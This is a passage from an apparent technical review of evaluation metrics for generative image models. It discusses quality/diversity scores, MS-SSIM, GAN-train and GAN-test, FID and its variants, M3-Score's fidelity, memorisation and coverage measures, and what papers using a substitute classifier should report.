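An exact copy of a training image has a distance of zero, so copying gives the highest possible quality. That maximum is a/(1 + a), which is 0.5 for a = 1, although Ben-Yosef and Weinshall describe the scale as running up to 1. The choice of layer and the scale of its features also affect the result.

Their diversity score is the square root of a product. One factor measures variety between classes. It is the entropy of the class proportions, divided by its maximum, when each image is assigned to its most probable class. Scaling the classifier's logits to make it more or less confident doesn't change these assignments, so it doesn't affect this factor, which is an advantage over the Inception Score.

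The other factor is meant to measure variety within classes. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of generated images, but the published formula averages over all pairs, including those from different classes. Suppose a generator draws ten digits equally often but always uses the same picture of each, and pictures of different digits have a similarity of 0.1. A tenth of the pairs are identical, so the average similarity is 0.19 and the factor is 0.81. Averaging only within each class would give 0, because the images in each class are all the same.

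Ben-Yosef and Weinshall also showed why a pair of scores is useful. After training a GAN, they varied the spread of its random input, which trades diversity against quality much as Brock and colleagues' truncation does. On CIFAR-10, the same trained model got very different Inception Scores depending on the spread, and the best score came at a narrower spread than the one used in training. Plotting quality against diversity for each spread shows the range of combinations the model can produce.

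At narrow spreads on CIFAR-10, an ordinary GAN without labels scored higher on quality than their own model but far lower on diversity, and when they looked at its images, most belonged to one class. They also offer a combined score, the square root of quality times diversity, for people who need a single number, but this again doesn't show quality and diversity separately.

### Variety within a class

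Detecting within-class collapse requires comparing the images with each other, usually with MS-SSIM, the similarity measure that Zhou and colleagues used on their AC-GAN variant. MS-SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows at several scales. Its maximum is 1, which means the images are identical.

In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) measured the variety of generated ImageNet images with multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), which is higher when images are more alike. For each class, they averaged the similarity of 100 random pairs of generated images, and did the same for real training images. The average over all classes was 0.18 for generated images and 0.05 for real ones. They also tracked the similarity during training to detect when a generator was collapsing.

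"Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs" reported that 84.7% of the classes had "diversity comparable to real ImageNet data". The standard was generous because it was set by the least varied real class, which had a similarity of 0.25. A generated class could pass while being far more repetitive than the real images of the same class. Comparing each generated class with those images would be fairer, and the paper's data also allow this.

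A generator that only reproduces a small set of stored pictures could also pass. If it had ten ordinary photographs for each class, a random pair from one class would be the same photograph one time in ten. If the other pairs had an average similarity of 0.05, the overall average would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145. This lower score would make it look more diverse than a GAN that makes new images and scores 0.18. MS-SSIM is much better at detecting a generator that draws nearly the same 7 every time than one that draws only ten different 7s.

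Odena and colleagues admit that they are "abusing" the similarity measure, which was designed to compare a compressed image with the original. They defend this partly by pointing out that it rates real images as more varied than generated ones, as it should. But images of random noise also differ greatly from each other, so low similarity is a good sign only if the images are recognisable.

MS-SSIM comparisons also require images of the same class. Rosca and colleagues, whose generators didn't take class labels, used MS-SSIM only for faces, because images from very different classes would look varied anyway. For digits, a classifier could first sort the generated images by class, provided that most of them are clear.

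Variety and clarity don't always trade off. In Odena and colleagues' results, the Inception network gave the intended label to at most 1% of the images in 74% of the less varied classes (those with a similarity of at least 0.25), and to more than 1% in 78% of the more varied classes. Narrowing a single model's input makes its images clearer and less varied, but a badly trained model can easily make images that are both unclear and repetitive.

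### When each image has an intended class

A class-conditional generator receives a class as part of its input, so every image it generates has a label. Odena and colleagues used these labels to measure how often the Inception network recognised the intended class. They preferred this accuracy to the Inception Score because it is easier to interpret, can be reported for each class, and counts a clear image of the wrong class as a mistake.

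Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, turned the idea into a pair of tests:

- **GAN-test:** train a classifier on real images and measure its accuracy on generated ones.
- **GAN-train:** train a classifier on generated images and measure its accuracy on real ones.

GAN-test mainly measures whether the images are recognisable. It doesn't measure variety, so a generator with one perfect picture per class would score 100%. The GAN-train score, which works the same way as Ravuri and Vinyals' accuracy test on ImageNet, also falls when the images lack variety. Both scores should come close to the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on real images. Shmelkov and colleagues take a GAN-test score well above that level as a sign that the generator has memorised training images.

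On MNIST, a classifier trained on real digits reached 99.3%. Digits from a GAN called SNGAN gave 99.2% on GAN-test and 99.0% on GAN-train, so there was almost nothing left to measure. The tests are more informative on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs:

| Images | Inception Score | FID | GAN-train | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 14.9 | 2.4 | 69.4% | – |
| SNGAN | 9.30 | 15.6 | 45.0% | 59.4% |
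| WGAN-GP | 9.10 | 15.6 | 26.7% | 40.4% |
| PixelCNN++ | 6.27 | 141.9 | 4.8% | 27.5% |

SNGAN and WGAN-GP have almost equal Inception Scores and FIDs, but SNGAN does far better on both GAN-train and GAN-test. PixelCNN++, a non-GAN model that generates images one pixel at a time, does much better on GAN-test than on GAN-train, which suggests that its images lack variety.

People didn't see the difference between SNGAN and WGAN-GP. Five volunteers compared images of the same class from the two GANs, and chose SNGAN's as more realistic in only 230 of 500 pairs. Shmelkov and colleagues conclude that human studies miss subtle but important differences. The tests may instead respond to something other than realism, such as features that help a network tell 100 classes apart. But the ranking of the GANs stayed the same when the researchers replaced the neural network with random forests, a very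 different kind of classifier, so it doesn't depend on one network.

GAN-train requires training a new classifier for every generator, which is easy for digits but takes a lot of compute for ImageNet. A drop in GAN-train accuracy could be caused by missing variety, unrealistic images or mixed-up classes, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which. Neither test works for a generator without labels.

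### FID and its network

The Fréchet Inception Distance needs no labels for the generated images or the real ones. A program runs both sets through the Inception network and keeps the 2,048 features that the network computes just before its class predictions. It then summarises each set by its average features, m, and a covariance matrix, C, which describes how the features vary together. With r for real and g for generated, the formula is

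FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr( C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½ ),

where Tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 0.5 and 0.6, the distance is 0.25 + 0.16, or 0.41.

Unlike the Inception Score, FID can detect within-class collapse. Two different 7s can get the same prediction but have different features, so a generator that always draws the same 7 produces features with too little variation.

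FID still combines poor image quality and low variety in one number. Shmelkov and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images and measured an FID of 27.1 against the originals. When they used only a random 5,000 of the images, with the same noise, the FID rose to 29.6. The higher FID alone doesn't show whether the images are noisier or less varied. GAN-test stayed at 95% while GAN-train fell from 91% to 80%, which correctly indicates a loss of variety.

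FID also depends on the number of images. For one generator of brain scans, *M3-Score* reports an average FID of 169.5 with 25 images and 67.3 with 500. Shmelkov and colleagues found two versions of FID in use, which differed in sample size and in how they estimated the covariance. For the same SNGAN on CIFAR-10, one gave 11.8 and the other 18.8.

FID also inherits the limits of the ImageNet-trained network, and its formula assumes the features follow a bell curve. Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) object to both in *APEX*. Their measure takes features from CLIP or DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. It projects the features onto many random lines and compares the real and generated values along each line. This avoids the bell-curve assumption, but someone still has to choose the network.

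The choice of distance measure can change a ranking. In *M3-Score*, a distance based on CLIP features placed artificial chest scans closer to real brain scans (0.664) than artificial brain scans from a weak generator (0.737). FID reversed the order, with 319.9 for the chest scans and 173.4 for the artificial brain scans. The weak generator's scans came from a different type of MRI than the real ones, which may explain part of the reversal.

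People who work with digits can compute the same formula from a digit classifier's features, but results from different classifiers wouldn't be comparable.

### Fidelity, memorisation and coverage

*M3-Score* proposes three separate measures for medical scans. They use features from RadioDINO, a network that learned from about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images:

- **Fidelity** compares average similarities. It adds the average similarity between two real images to that between two generated ones, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a real and a generated image. The result is about zero if the two sets have the same distribution.
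- **Memorisation** is the share of generated images that lie closer to a real image than a typical real image lies to its nearest real neighbour.
- **Coverage** is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby, where "nearby" means no further than the fifth-nearest real image.

The researchers tested these on sets of 500 brain scans:

| Images | Fidelity (lower is better) | Memorisation | Coverage |
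|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans from other patients | 0 | 0.478 | 0.970 |
| Diffusion model | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.384 |
| Weaker generator | 0.216 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Diffusion model, half replaced by near-copies of real scans | 0.017 | 0.506 | 0.982 |

The diffusion model's scans looked plausible but covered only 38% of the real ones, which a single distance would not have shown. Coverage also avoids a fault in the older recall measure, which sets its distances from the generated images. When the researchers deleted 80% of the generated scans, the remaining ones were further apart, so a larger area around each counted as covered and recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308. Coverage correctly fell from 0.384 to 0.152.

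The memorisation measure is less convincing. Copying half the scans raised it to 0.506, but new scans from other patients scored 0.478. A perfect generator's scans should score about the same as those from new patients, so a value near 0.5 could mean either ideal scans or extensive copying. Counting only images that are almost identical to a real one would distinguish the two better.

Fidelity can also fail to reflect serious damage to an image. When the researchers put a black square in the middle of real scans, the distance from the originals was 0.044, smaller than the 0.073 for the diffusion model. They describe this as robustness to artefacts, but a doctor could hardly use a brain scan with its centre blacked out. The tests rely mainly on one collection of brain scans, and the researchers warn against using the measures outside radiology without a different network.

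### What to state about a substitute classifier

None of these measures makes the classifier irrelevant. A paper that reports a score from a substitute classifier should therefore state:

- **The label list**, including any reject class.
- **The architecture**, along with the training data and the length of training.
- **The accuracy on held-out real images**, meaning images that played no part in training or tuning the classifier.
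- **The calibration**, for example the gap between confidence and accuracy on held-out images, and the temperature if the researchers used temperature scaling.
- **The preprocessing**, such as the image size, the method of resizing, the range of pixel values and the treatment of colour.
- **The number of generated images and splits**, and whether the program shuffled the images first.
- **The score of held-out real images** under the same classifier, with the same number of images per split. MNIST has only 10,000 test images, so a comparison with 50,000 generated ones needs splits of equal size.
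- **A link to the trained weights**, with the code that prepares the images.

Some papers already do part of this. Rosca and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 classifier and give its error rate and its score for real test images. Shmelkov and colleagues say they averaged ten splits of 5,000 images and corrected the program for the Inception network's 1,008 outputs.

The weights are the most useful item, but other researchers also need the preprocessing code, because the same network can give different predictions if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.
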